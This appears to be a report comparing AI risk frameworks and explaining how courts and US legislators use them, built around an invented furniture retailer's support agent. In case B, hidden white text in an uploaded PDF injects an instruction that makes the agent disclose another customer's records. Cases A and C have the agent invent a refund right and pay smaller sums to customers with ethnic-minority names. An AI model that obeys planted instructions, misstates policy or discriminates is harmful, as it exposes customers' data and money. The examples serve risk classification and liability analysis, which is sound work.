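Suppose a company wants to know which part of the EU AI Act deals with OWASP's misinformation risk. One crosswalk relates misinformation to NIST's information integrity because both concern false content. Another relates information integrity to the Act's duty to label deepfakes because both concern deception. Each match is reasonable, but together they link misinformation, such as a chatbot stating the wrong refund period, to a rule about labelling deepfakes. The company could comply fully with that rule while its chatbot kept misstating the refund period.

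Broad categories cause a similar problem. NIST's information security category includes both prompt injection and model theft, which need different defences. A company that uses this category to match one to the other learns only that both are security problems.

Some matches between frameworks can safely be chained together. If A is part of B and B is part of C, then A is part of C, as long as everyone has compared the items in the same sense. Overlaps can't be chained like this. Scarfone and colleagues also warn against assuming that A helps to achieve B in the same way that B helps to achieve C. Their method can automatically convert most matches from one set of relationships to another, but a specialist has to re-examine an overlap because the word "overlap" doesn't specify what the two items share.

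### OWASP's crosswalk and appendix

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, matches 51 entries from four lists of AI security risks to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's, ISO's, MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act. It is open-source, and OWASP suggests using it to find out which controls address a particular risk and where a company has gaps.

An earlier version of *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, from April 2026, had 41 entries from three lists: ten on language models, ten on agents and 21 on data security. Guilherme Junior explains in the crosswalk that each file shows which of a framework's controls address a given vulnerability. A match therefore means "control for", which is much clearer than a pair of codes with no stated relationship. But this description fits some frameworks better than others. ATLAS mainly catalogues attack techniques,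 so a match to ATLAS may show how an attacker would exploit the risk, while a match to the AI Act points to a legal duty.

The April version also had a web page where companies could score their coverage. The lowest grade, "self-assessed", relied entirely on boxes the user ticked. The highest required test results or other evidence for at least 20 of the 41 entries.

A crosswalk can go out of date even if all its matches were originally correct. The April version offered a checklist for complying with the AI Act by August 2026, but in May the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The April version also used OWASP's 2025 numbering, so a company that matched it to the current Top 10 by code number would apply the controls for a leaked system prompt to false answers.

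The security policy for the earlier version treats an inaccurate match, such as a wrong citation of the AI Act, as a vulnerability that users can report. OWASP aims to acknowledge a report within five business days, assess it within ten, and fix a confirmed error or publish an advisory within 30 days. If a correction requires a lot of rework, the maintainers publish a notice before they release the new version. The policy is sensible for a document that companies may use for compliance, but it won't help a company that copied the table into its own spreadsheet and never checked the original again.

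The appendix to the 2026 Top 10 is a smaller crosswalk that covers only the ten LLM risks. SC Media counts nine frameworks in it, and Cyber Security News names eight of them: OWASP's own lists for agents and data security; MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile; and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the EU AI Act is among the eight, so a company that needs those two would do better to start with the September crosswalk.

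### ATLAS cases sorted by OWASP category

Most crosswalks compare the wording of two documents. In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, a paper for the Americas Conference on Information Systems (AMCIS), Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) instead compared two frameworks using documented attacks. They coded 52 case studies from ATLAS against the OWASP Top 10 using directed content analysis, in which researchers begin with fixed categories and decide which of them each text fits.

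Comparing the ATLAS cases with the OWASP categories revealed "substantial but uneven alignment" and three types of gap. One is that the ATLAS cases contain few examples of some OWASP categories. Misinformation is probably one of these categories, since ATLAS includes only what adversaries do.

The second gap concerns vulnerabilities that depend on the type of data a system handles, such as text, images or sound. For example, patterned glasses can fool a face-recognition camera, but this attack doesn't fit naturally on a list about language models.

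Third, the OWASP list does not capture how attackers prepare, for instance by researching a target or setting up false accounts. This is probably the least serious gap for OWASP's readers, because a developer can't stop a stranger from registering a web address. But an investigator reconstructing an attack needs to know that it happened.

The result is encouraging for anyone who uses both frameworks, but it has limits. MITRE decides which cases to publish, so a category with few cases in ATLAS may still be common in practice. A case can also fit an OWASP category without showing that the category is equivalent to any ATLAS technique. For example, the theft of customer records through an AI assistant would fit under sensitive information disclosure, but so would a theft that used a completely different technique.

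### Three verdicts on one system

Dhiman's more basic objection to many crosswalks is that assessments under ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act give verdicts on different matters. As with the lender's credit-scoring system, the legal category can be high while the measured risk is low, or the reverse. Dhiman therefore argues that a company should "preserve, not average, the three verdicts".

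One of Dhiman's examples is hospital software that sorts medical scans so that radiologists see urgent ones first. Suppose the hospital turns three assessments of this software into scores out of five. It gives the software 5 because the Act classes it as high-risk, 2 because tests under the NIST framework found little remaining risk, and 2 because its management system has good controls. The average is 3, or "medium". If the hospital's lawyers review only systems that score 4 or more, they will not see this one, even though the law regulates it heavily. The average is meaningless because the legal category is not a quantity, so good test results cannot offset it.

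The same reasoning applies to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover an organisation's management rather than a particular AI system. Dhiman writes that treating the voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with the statute is "a category error with liability consequences".

Dhiman argues that much of the underlying work is the same for all three frameworks, and proposes that companies avoid repeating it by keeping a single library of controls and evidence, with each item linked to every framework it serves. For the hospital software, one set of clinical, robustness and security tests could support the Act's requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity, NIST's traits of safety and security, and the relevant ISO controls.

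Suppose a hospital must follow three frameworks that each call for 40 documents. If it prepares them separately, it needs 120. If 25 documents can serve all three frameworks, it needs those 25 plus 15 more for each framework, or 70 in total. Nobody has yet measured the saving from Dhiman's scheme, which Dhiman lists as future work. Someone also has to maintain the links whenever a framework changes.

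A shared document may be adequate for one purpose but not another. A company-wide policy on data quality might satisfy an ISO auditor, but the Act's rules on data require evidence about the data behind a particular high-risk system. The argument for a shared library therefore supports sharing evidence, but it gives no reason to merge the judgments about whether that evidence meets each framework's requirements.

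### Three failures of one support agent

An invented example shows how much the verdicts can differ for a single product. An online retailer sells furniture in the EU and uses an AI agent for customer support. A software supplier built the agent on another company's language model. The agent answers questions, reads files that customers upload, looks up orders and can make goodwill payments of up to €50 when a delivery goes wrong. It tells customers that it is an AI system.

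#### Case A: an invented refund right

A customer asks a retailer's AI agent whether they can return a made-to-measure sofa if it doesn't suit the room. The agent replies that customers can return any sofa within 60 days for a full refund. The retailer has no such policy, and nobody has attacked the agent. The customer relies on the answer and buys the sofa for €900. The retailer refuses to take it back, and the customer resells it for €500, losing €400.

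*LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, a Japanese translation of the entry in OWASP's 2025 edition, describes misinformation as a serious vulnerability and gives Air Canada's chatbot as an example. This use of "vulnerability" is broader than a flaw that someone can exploit. ATLAS does not cover the Air Canada case, a limit that Huwyler (2025) also criticises in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*.

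NIST classes the agent's wrong answer as confabulation and the customer's €400 loss as harm to a person. ISO/IEC 42001 has no category for the error, but under it the retailer should have assessed how wrong answers could affect customers. Under the EU AI Act, the retailer has met its duty to disclose that the agent is a machine, and the duty of accuracy applies only to high-risk systems, so the customer would have to use other law to recover the €400.

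#### Case B: another customer's records

Somebody posing as a customer uploads a PDF receipt containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the agent to fetch another customer's records. The agent has access to every customer's records, and it displays the other customer's name, address and order history in the chat.

This case fits the security lists best. In OWASP's terms, it is prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and probably excessive agency, since the agent should not need access to everyone's records to handle one complaint. OWASP's separate list for agents is also relevant. ATLAS covers the injection and the removal of the data. NIST's profile covers the case under information security and data privacy, and ISO/IEC 42001 would direct attention to how the retailer managed its data and its supplier.

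The AI Act contributes little because its cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5) apply to high-risk systems, and this agent is probably not one. EU data protection law, which is separate, protects the customer's records.

Even a taxonomy meant to bring the different specialists together leaves a choice about where to put case B. Huwyler's has nine domains and lists prompt injection under "misuse" but leaks of personal data under "privacy". Huwyler classified all 133 incidents in a sample from the AI Incident Database, with 61 per cent under misuse and 27 per cent under unreliable outputs. That doesn't show that two people would put case B in the same domain.

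#### Case C: smaller payments for some names

Over a year, 2,000 customers make nearly identical complaints about late deliveries. The agent pays an average of €14 to the 500 customers whose names are common in one ethnic minority, and €20 to the other 1,500. Nobody told it to consider names. Together the 500 receive €3,000 less than they would have at the higher average, but none of them can see this from their own payment.

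NIST's framework classifies this as harmful bias. Huwyler's taxonomy also has a bias domain, which includes "allocational harm". The term usually means that a system gives one group less money or opportunity than another.

The security lists have no entry for discrimination in the payments an agent sets. OWASP's 2025 text on misinformation mentions bias in training data as one cause of false statements, but a payment of €14 is not a false statement. It would be a mistake to classify the case as excessive agency because the agent sets the amounts itself, since an agent with exactly the permissions it needs can still discriminate. ATLAS does not apply either.

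Under ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer's impact assessment should have considered effects on groups as well as individuals. The assessment might or might not have led someone to compare payments by name, depending on how the retailer carried it out.

The agent is also probably outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list. Annex III includes access to essential services, but under that heading it lists uses such as creditworthiness checks, some insurance pricing and public benefits, not a shop's goodwill payments. Profiling customers would not change this, because the rule on profiling only stops systems already on the list from claiming an exemption. If the retailer also let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness for buying a sofa in instalments, the agent would probably become high-risk. Discrimination law may apply in either case.

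This reverses the assessments of the hospital software, because the unequal payments could be an urgent risk under NIST's framework even though the software stays in a low-risk legal category under the AI Act.

| Framework | Case A: invented refund right | Case B: disclosed records | Case C: unequal payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Misinformation | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and probably excessive agency | No entry |
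| MITRE ATLAS | Not covered | Prompt injection, then exfiltration | Not covered |
| NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | Confabulation | Information security and data privacy | Harmful bias |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No category, but the retailer should assess the effect of wrong answers | No category, but controls on data and suppliers are relevant | No category, but the impact assessment should consider groups |
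| EU AI Act | Transparency duty only | Probably transparency duty only | Probably transparency duty only |

A crosswalk that begins with OWASP's ten LLM risks would not reveal the gap in case C. None of the ten rows is about biased payments, so none would lead the retailer to NIST's category of harmful bias. The retailer could find controls for all ten risks and never test whether a customer's name affects the payment. Scarfone and colleagues suggest examining pairs in both directions, because this can uncover relationships that the specialists had missed. If the retailer began with NIST's twelve risks, it would find that harmful bias has no match in OWASP's list.

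## How courts use voluntary frameworks as evidence

Voluntary frameworks are not law, so courts in common-law countries normally treat them as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. If the furniture retailer's customers sued in one of these countries, the judge would not have to decide which framework classified the failure correctly. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed 107 American cases in which judges discussed industry standards, many of them about machinery, vehicles or household products. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and breaking one rarely did so by itself.

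The survey has weaknesses. Hurwitz and Lu found the cases through keyword searches, and ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the chapters that analyse them. One footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which appears to combine two separate cases. But the main finding doesn't depend on any single citation, because it matches what American courts have held since the 1930s.

### From the complaint to the jury

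The parties to an American lawsuit have several chances to argue about a framework. In England, and usually in Canada, the judge also does the jury's work, but the arguments are much the same.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out what the defendant allegedly did and why it was unlawful. The defendant can immediately ask the court to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a valid claim. Lawyers often plead several legal theories together. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes one example, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, in which a woman alleges that a chatbot turned her photographs into sexual images. Her claims against its developer include negligence, three kinds of product defect, deceptive business practices and public nuisance.

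At this stage, a document about known risks can support an allegation that the defendant had notice. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in July 2026, a pastor alleges that following ChatGPT's health advice led to a nearly fatal blood clot in the lung. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the complaint relies on OpenAI's system card (a published account of a model's risks and tests), which mentioned emotional overreliance before the injury.

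Lawyers can use incident reports in the same way. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, accuses five AI companies of letting agents act without human control. One of its examples is the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Nobody has yet proved the allegations in either complaint.

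If the claim survives, each side must hand over relevant documents in *discovery*. Companies that follow a risk framework produce many of these, including the risk assessments and statement of applicability that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A dated test of 500 refund answers would help the retailer, while a risk assessment entry that rated wrong refund answers as a serious risk but recorded no action would help the customer. Keeping no records is also risky, because the claimant can then argue that the company had no safety process. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) adds that version histories and audit trails can help resolve arguments about causation before they become expensive.

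Jurors usually can't judge a model's training or safeguards, so each side calls experts. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the judge first checks that an expert's method is reliable. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018), in which the court excluded an expert's opinion on warnings because the expert had mentioned a safety standard without applying it. Testimony that the retailer "did not follow NIST" could be excluded for the same reason if the expert said nothing more. The expert would do better to identify the part of the framework that calls for testing, explain why it suits a customer-service agent, and show which test would have exposed the error. Where no standard fits exactly, courts sometimes let an expert use an equivalent one and let the jury decide how much weight to give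 the comparison.

The judge can still exclude a relevant framework under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Jurors might mistake an official-looking document for the law. The document also has to fit the defendant's role. In *Almonte v. Averna* (2015), a court rejected an expert's use of federal workplace safety rules against a manufacturer because no evidence showed that the rules reflected manufacturers' practice. It accepted the same expert's analysis under an engineering standard. A developer could object in the same way to a framework item meant for deployers.

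*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) is the closest parallel to a courtroom dispute over an AI taxonomy. Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, an engineering society's taxonomy of driving automation, to show that its system was only "level 2" and needed a driver's constant supervision. The plaintiffs argued that citing it would unfairly prejudice the jury. The judge let Tesla use the taxonomy, and the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

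Jurors who hear about a framework weigh it with the other evidence. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), another case in Hurwitz and Lu's survey, the judge considered ISO standards trustworthy enough for the jury to hear, but would not tell jurors that violating one was automatically negligent.

### Custom and reasonable care

The leading American case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugboats that missed a storm warning because they had no radio receivers. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, so the owners could argue that no custom required them. Judge Learned Hand found the owners negligent anyway, observing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law, courts likewise consider custom but are not bound by it where a reasonable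 person would not follow it.

A company can follow every item in a framework and still be negligent if the framework omits an obvious precaution. It can also ignore the framework and still meet the legal standard of care, unless a statute gives the framework more weight, as some state laws do.

Custom is persuasive mainly because it reflects experience. Engineers who write a ladder standard know how thousands of people have fallen off ladders. AI frameworks are too new to reflect much experience of this kind, and Hurwitz and Lu suggest that courts may reasonably find them less persuasive for that reason.

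In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Fryc makes the much stronger claim that courts "are already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. But in the discussion of litigation, Fryc writes only that courts *can* use them. The two decisions cited on the standard of care, *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000) and *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), are general negligence cases from years before NIST published its framework in 2023.

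Hurwitz and Lu write that courts have adopted few of the AI frameworks, and they give no example of a court that has. A web search in December 2026 also found no judgment that uses the NIST framework to set the standard of care. This is weak evidence that courts have not used it, because many rulings are available only in legal databases and a judge can admit a framework at trial without writing an opinion about it. Fryc's claim is plausible as a prediction, since lawyers have good reason to offer the framework as evidence and the ordinary rules would often allow it.

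### The Hand formula

Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Judge Hand proposed a test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Under this test, a company that skips a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose the retailer could pay $60,000 a year for staff to approve every refund promise and every request for customer records. The figures in the table are invented.

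| Type of failure | Probability in a year (P) | Loss if it happens (L) | Expected loss (P × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Error without an attacker | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | | | $70,000 |

An analyst who used only MITRE ATLAS would count only the attacks and reject the safeguard, because it costs $60,000 and would prevent $20,000 in losses. An analyst who used the NIST framework would also count the errors, which bring the savings to $70,000, more than the safeguard costs. The $50,000 saved on errors would not justify the safeguard by itself either. The retailer's security team and customer-service team could therefore each reject the safeguard for sensible reasons, and the retailer as a whole would still be negligent.

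The calculation assumes that the safeguard would prevent every loss. If staff caught only 80 per cent of the losses, the saving would be $56,000 and the formula would not require the safeguard. The break-even point is about 86 per cent.

A cheaper precaution can also change whether the retailer needs the $60,000 safeguard. Suppose that $10,000 of testing would prevent $40,000 of the error losses. The retailer should clearly pay for the tests, but the remaining $30,000 of expected losses would then be too little to justify the safeguard. A claimant's lawyer therefore looks for the cheapest precaution that would have prevented the client's loss.

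Nobody knows the real probabilities this precisely. If the chance of an attack were 7 per cent instead of 2, attacks alone would justify the safeguard, and the public incident counts discussed earlier are too unreliable to distinguish the two figures. In practice, judges usually ask jurors whether the defendant took reasonable care, without giving them a calculation to do. The formula still shows why the choice of framework matters, because a company that leaves out a type of foreseeable loss will undervalue its precautions, and a court may count that loss even if the company did not.

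### Strict liability and punitive damages

In a strict liability claim, the jury is supposed to judge the product, not how careful the manufacturer was. American courts disagree on whether industry standards are relevant to that judgment. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer cannot use compliance with industry standards or government regulations to show that a design was safe under the risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its usefulness. The court reasoned that such evidence diverts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct and the opinion of whoever wrote the standard.

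Most states and federal courts consider industry standards, according to Fryc. In *Covell v. Bell Sports* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed evidence that a bicycle helmet met a federal minimum standard. California's Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), but only on limited points, such as whether a safer design was feasible and what it would cost, and not as proof that the manufacturer had been careful.

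Under the American Law Institute's later Restatement on product liability, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance counts in the manufacturer's favour but does not rule out a defect. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are neither statutes nor regulations, so ignoring them would not make a product defective under this provision.

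A developer with good NIST records might therefore be able to show them to a California jury for a limited purpose, but probably not to a jury in a Pennsylvania design-defect trial. Fryc writes that following widely adopted standards "can prove dispositive in most strict liability cases". This is too optimistic, because even courts that admit evidence of compliance usually treat it as one factor among several.

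The manufacturer's conduct matters again when a claimant asks for *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant for conduct worse than carelessness, such as consciously disregarding a danger. Compliance with standards usually helps the defendant against such claims. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), which Hurwitz and Lu cite, a court rejected punitive damages before trial where a forklift met the relevant industry and workplace standards.

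Compliance is not a complete defence, however. Fryc gives two examples from the car industry. In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), the manufacturer had followed industry standards but resisted safer designs for economic reasons. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the company had followed industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and neither warned customers nor fixed it.

*Flax* should worry companies that follow an AI framework only on paper. Frameworks encourage a company to record the risks that remain after it has applied its controls. That record is good evidence of care if the company then deals with those risks sensibly, but if it does nothing, the record shows that it knew about them.

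### When the frameworks conflict

Each side in a lawsuit will choose the framework that helps it. In a dispute over a false refund promise, the retailer's expert might testify that a review against ATLAS had found no serious problems. The customer's expert would cite misinformation in the OWASP list and confabulation in NIST's profile. In *Anderson v. Hedstrom* (1999), two standards organisations had different approaches to product warnings, and Hurwitz and Lu report that this conflict created a triable dispute over whether the warning was adequate. A conflict between frameworks may therefore prevent either side from winning before trial, which makes the case more expensive for both.

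Conflict between frameworks also makes it harder to prove that following any one of them is customary. Suppose that, of 100 online retailers, 40 mainly use the NIST framework, 25 use ISO/IEC 42001, 20 use the OWASP list and 15 use nothing, so no framework has a majority. If 80 of the 100 test their chatbot's refund answers before launch, a claimant can still prove a custom of testing without showing which framework it came from. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), New York's highest court similarly let the jury consider businesses' widespread use of shatterproof glass in shower doors as evidence of custom.

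Foreseeability is easier for the claimant to show, because one credible list may be enough. Och notes that claimants can point to widely recognised categories such as bias, hallucination and overreliance to show that harm of the same general type was foreseeable. OWASP's 2025 edition gives Air Canada's chatbot as an example of misinformation, so a retailer would struggle to argue in 2026 that it was unforeseeable that a chatbot might invent a refund policy. Pointing out that ATLAS omits such errors wouldn't help the retailer much.

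Differences between frameworks help claimants prove that a harm was foreseeable, but they also help defendants deny that any single framework was customary. Foreseeability alone does not make a company negligent. Several of NIST's twelve risks apply to almost every generative AI product, and no developer could remove them all.

The date of each edition matters too. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), a Mississippi court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. By the same reasoning, OWASP's edition of August 2026 would be poor evidence of what a retailer should have known that June, though the earlier editions might suffice. Courts are more willing to consider a later standard as evidence that a safer design was possible, and a federal appeals court allowed one for that purpose in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008).

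#### Public commitments

A company can also create evidence against itself by promising to follow a framework. Och warns that claimants can present such promises as a self-imposed duty that the company failed to meet. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a complaint by a woman who told OpenAI that a ChatGPT user was producing defamatory reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues. She argues in part that the user's conduct broke OpenAI's own usage policies and that the company knew but chose not to intervene.

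A company's promise to follow an industry policy does not automatically create a legal duty. In the *Syngenta* corn litigation (2017), which concerned purely financial losses, a federal court refused to find a duty of care merely because the company had allegedly undertaken to follow such a policy. Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts typically want proof that somebody relied on the undertaking or that it increased the risk.

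A company's promise to follow a voluntary framework may show what precautions it thought reasonable, even if the promise creates no duty. The promise may also be false. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), the court allowed expert opinions that a company had advertised compliance with a standard without testing for it, which was relevant to both negligence and warranty. A retailer whose website says it "follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" should therefore be able to show what it did to follow it. Och advises companies to keep such policies but to make them realistic and carry them out.

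### What courts have decided about AI

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a well-known but narrow decision. The tribunal found that the airline had failed in its duty of care. It did not decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether Air Canada's chatbot was defective, because a claim for negligent misrepresentation raises neither question. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a claimant can sometimes win without an expert or a risk framework, especially when the company's own website contradicts its chatbot.

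*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went further on product liability. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. Setzer had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 a federal district court in Florida refused to dismiss several of the claims.

The developers argued that their app was a service, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the court treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about its ideas or expression. Under that distinction, a claimant would do better to challenge a missing safeguard than the words of a particular answer, though the two may be hard to separate when the product's main function is to produce words.

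The court also considered whether developers owe users a duty of care because of foreseeable risks, and it let the negligence claim continue. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* examines this issue. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) reports that the court also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because it had supplied technical infrastructure essential to the app. A retailer's customer could try the same argument against the company that built the underlying model.

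Lawyers' summaries of *Garcia* differ on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. ArentFox Schiff reports that the court rejected this defence, but Bloomberg Government reports that the ruling did not address it. Bloomberg Government's account fits better with Hurwitz and Lu's description, which mentions only free speech. The court declined at this early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech in every case.

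No court decided whether Character.AI was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. The judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges must when a defendant asks for dismissal. In July 2025 the judge refused to certify an immediate appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported the agreement that ended the dispute. Later claimants can therefore usefully cite the ruling on the motion to dismiss, but other courts are free to disagree with it.

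The best-known rulings of 2026 did not fill this gap:

- In February, Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a California judge's order, brought together a group of lawsuits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them. The order concerned coordination, not duty or defect.
- In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports. The verdict in *K.G.M. v. Meta* supports the idea that a digital design can be negligent, but it was about social media, not AI chatbots.
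- In a separate case over a murder and suicide, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the claim against OpenAI. Courthouse News reports that the dispute was about whether a similar case in a state court should go first.
- In July, Google failed to end a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That claim is for defamation, so a win for Starbuck would not establish that the AI was a defective product.

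Duty is also disputed in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether free speech protects the company.

Whether AI systems count as products is also unsettled. *Garcia* suggests that they can, but *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service and may not extend strict liability to language models. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* finds that courts have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for AI, and that causation and proof remain central.

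### Negligence in cases A, B and C

A common-law court would probably treat case A, the invented refund right, much like *Moffatt*. The retailer owed its customer reasonable care, the agent's answer was wrong, and the customer relied on it and lost €400. The retailer could argue that the customer should have checked the written returns policy, but Air Canada made a similar argument and lost. The customer may not even need negligence law, because the agent's promise could have become part of the contract. OWASP and NIST would help show that the error was foreseeable, though a customer with a screenshot of the promise might not need to cite them.

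The frameworks would be more useful in case B, where customer records were disclosed. Prompt injection is a well-known attack, and the retailer could have limited the agent to the records of the customer it was talking to. That precaution would probably have cost little. Blaming the attacker is a weak excuse, because the precaution is meant to prevent exactly this kind of attack.

Case B is difficult because negligence normally requires actual damage, and disclosing a name, address and order history may cause none that a court will compensate. The claim would be much stronger if, for example, a stalker used the address to find and injure the customer. Without harm of that kind, the customer in case B could have a weaker negligence claim than the customer who bought the sofa, even though the failure in case B is the one that best fits the security lists.

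The smaller payments in case C are the weakest basis for a negligence claim. The 500 affected customers received an average of €6 less than the others, and since goodwill payments are voluntary, the retailer may not have owed them anything. Courts are also wary of claims for purely financial loss, so a duty of care is unlikely. NIST's category of harmful bias would help to prove that the problem was foreseeable, but it can't establish that duty. The customers would do better under discrimination law, which often doesn't require proof of carelessness.

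## How US legislators and regulators use the frameworks

In a negligence case a voluntary framework is only evidence, but a legislature can give it more force by writing it into a statute. American states have used or proposed four main ways of doing this:

- A duty: the company must follow the framework, or at least take it into account, and breaks the law if it doesn't.
- An affirmative defence: the company may ignore the framework, but following it helps the company avoid liability if it breaks some other rule.
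- A presumption: the court presumes that a company following the framework met its legal duties.
- A disclosure: the company must publish how far it uses such frameworks.

If a statute required lenders to follow the NIST framework, a lender that didn't follow it would be breaking the law. If the statute instead offered a defence or a presumption to lenders that followed the framework, the lender would be worse off only if it were accused of breaking another rule, because it couldn't rely on that protection. A disclosure law would only require the lender to state publicly that it doesn't follow the framework.

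### Colorado's 2024 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) combined a duty, a defence and a presumption. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact that nobody intended.

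Deployers also had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act. Reasonableness also depended on the deployer's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data, so the Act did not require deployers to carry out every item in a framework. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

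The defence was harder to satisfy than the duty. A company had to discover the violation through user feedback that it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then cure it. It also had to comply with the NIST framework *and* ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act, or with one designated by the attorney general. Under a literal reading, a company that followed only the NIST framework could meet the duty but not qualify for the defence. The legislators may have meant "or" instead of "and", but no court ever had to decide.

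A deployer that complied with its duties under the Act, including the risk management programme, was presumed to have used reasonable care, so the presumption depended on the frameworks only indirectly.

The General Assembly limited both the defence and the presumption to enforcement actions by the attorney general, so a company could not have used either against an injured person who sued. A rejected job applicant, for example, could still sue the employer under ordinary discrimination law.

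### The repeal

The Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but wanted changes from the start because it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). In a special session in August 2025, the legislature only postponed the start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. The governor set up a working group that October, and the legislature adopted the group's March 2026 proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

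Meanwhile xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, had challenged the Act in federal court, and the US Justice Department had joined the case on xAI's side. The court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the Act, or any replacement passed in that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the old Act was due to take effect.

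The NIST defence did not survive in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), although some commentaries say it did. The signed text contains no affirmative defence and no reference to NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or any other AI risk framework. It also provides that compliance with the new Act is no defence to a breach of any other law. Part of the confusion may come from the new Act's reuse of the old section numbers. Section 6-1-1706(3) contained the defence in the 2024 Act and now contains a period for curing violations.

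The cure period lasts 60 days from the attorney general's notice. The attorney general can refuse it if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision expires in 2030. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the cure period replaces the old defences. It is easier to use than they were because a company doesn't have to follow a framework or find the violation itself.

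The new Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences decisions in seven areas, including employment, lending and health care. Deployers must tell people that they use it. If the outcome is adverse, they must explain the technology's role within 30 days, offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, provide human review. Developers must give deployers information about intended uses, training data and known limitations.

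The Colorado attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date and has scheduled a hearing on the draft for 26 October 2026, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The official summary of the draft, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), names no risk framework either.

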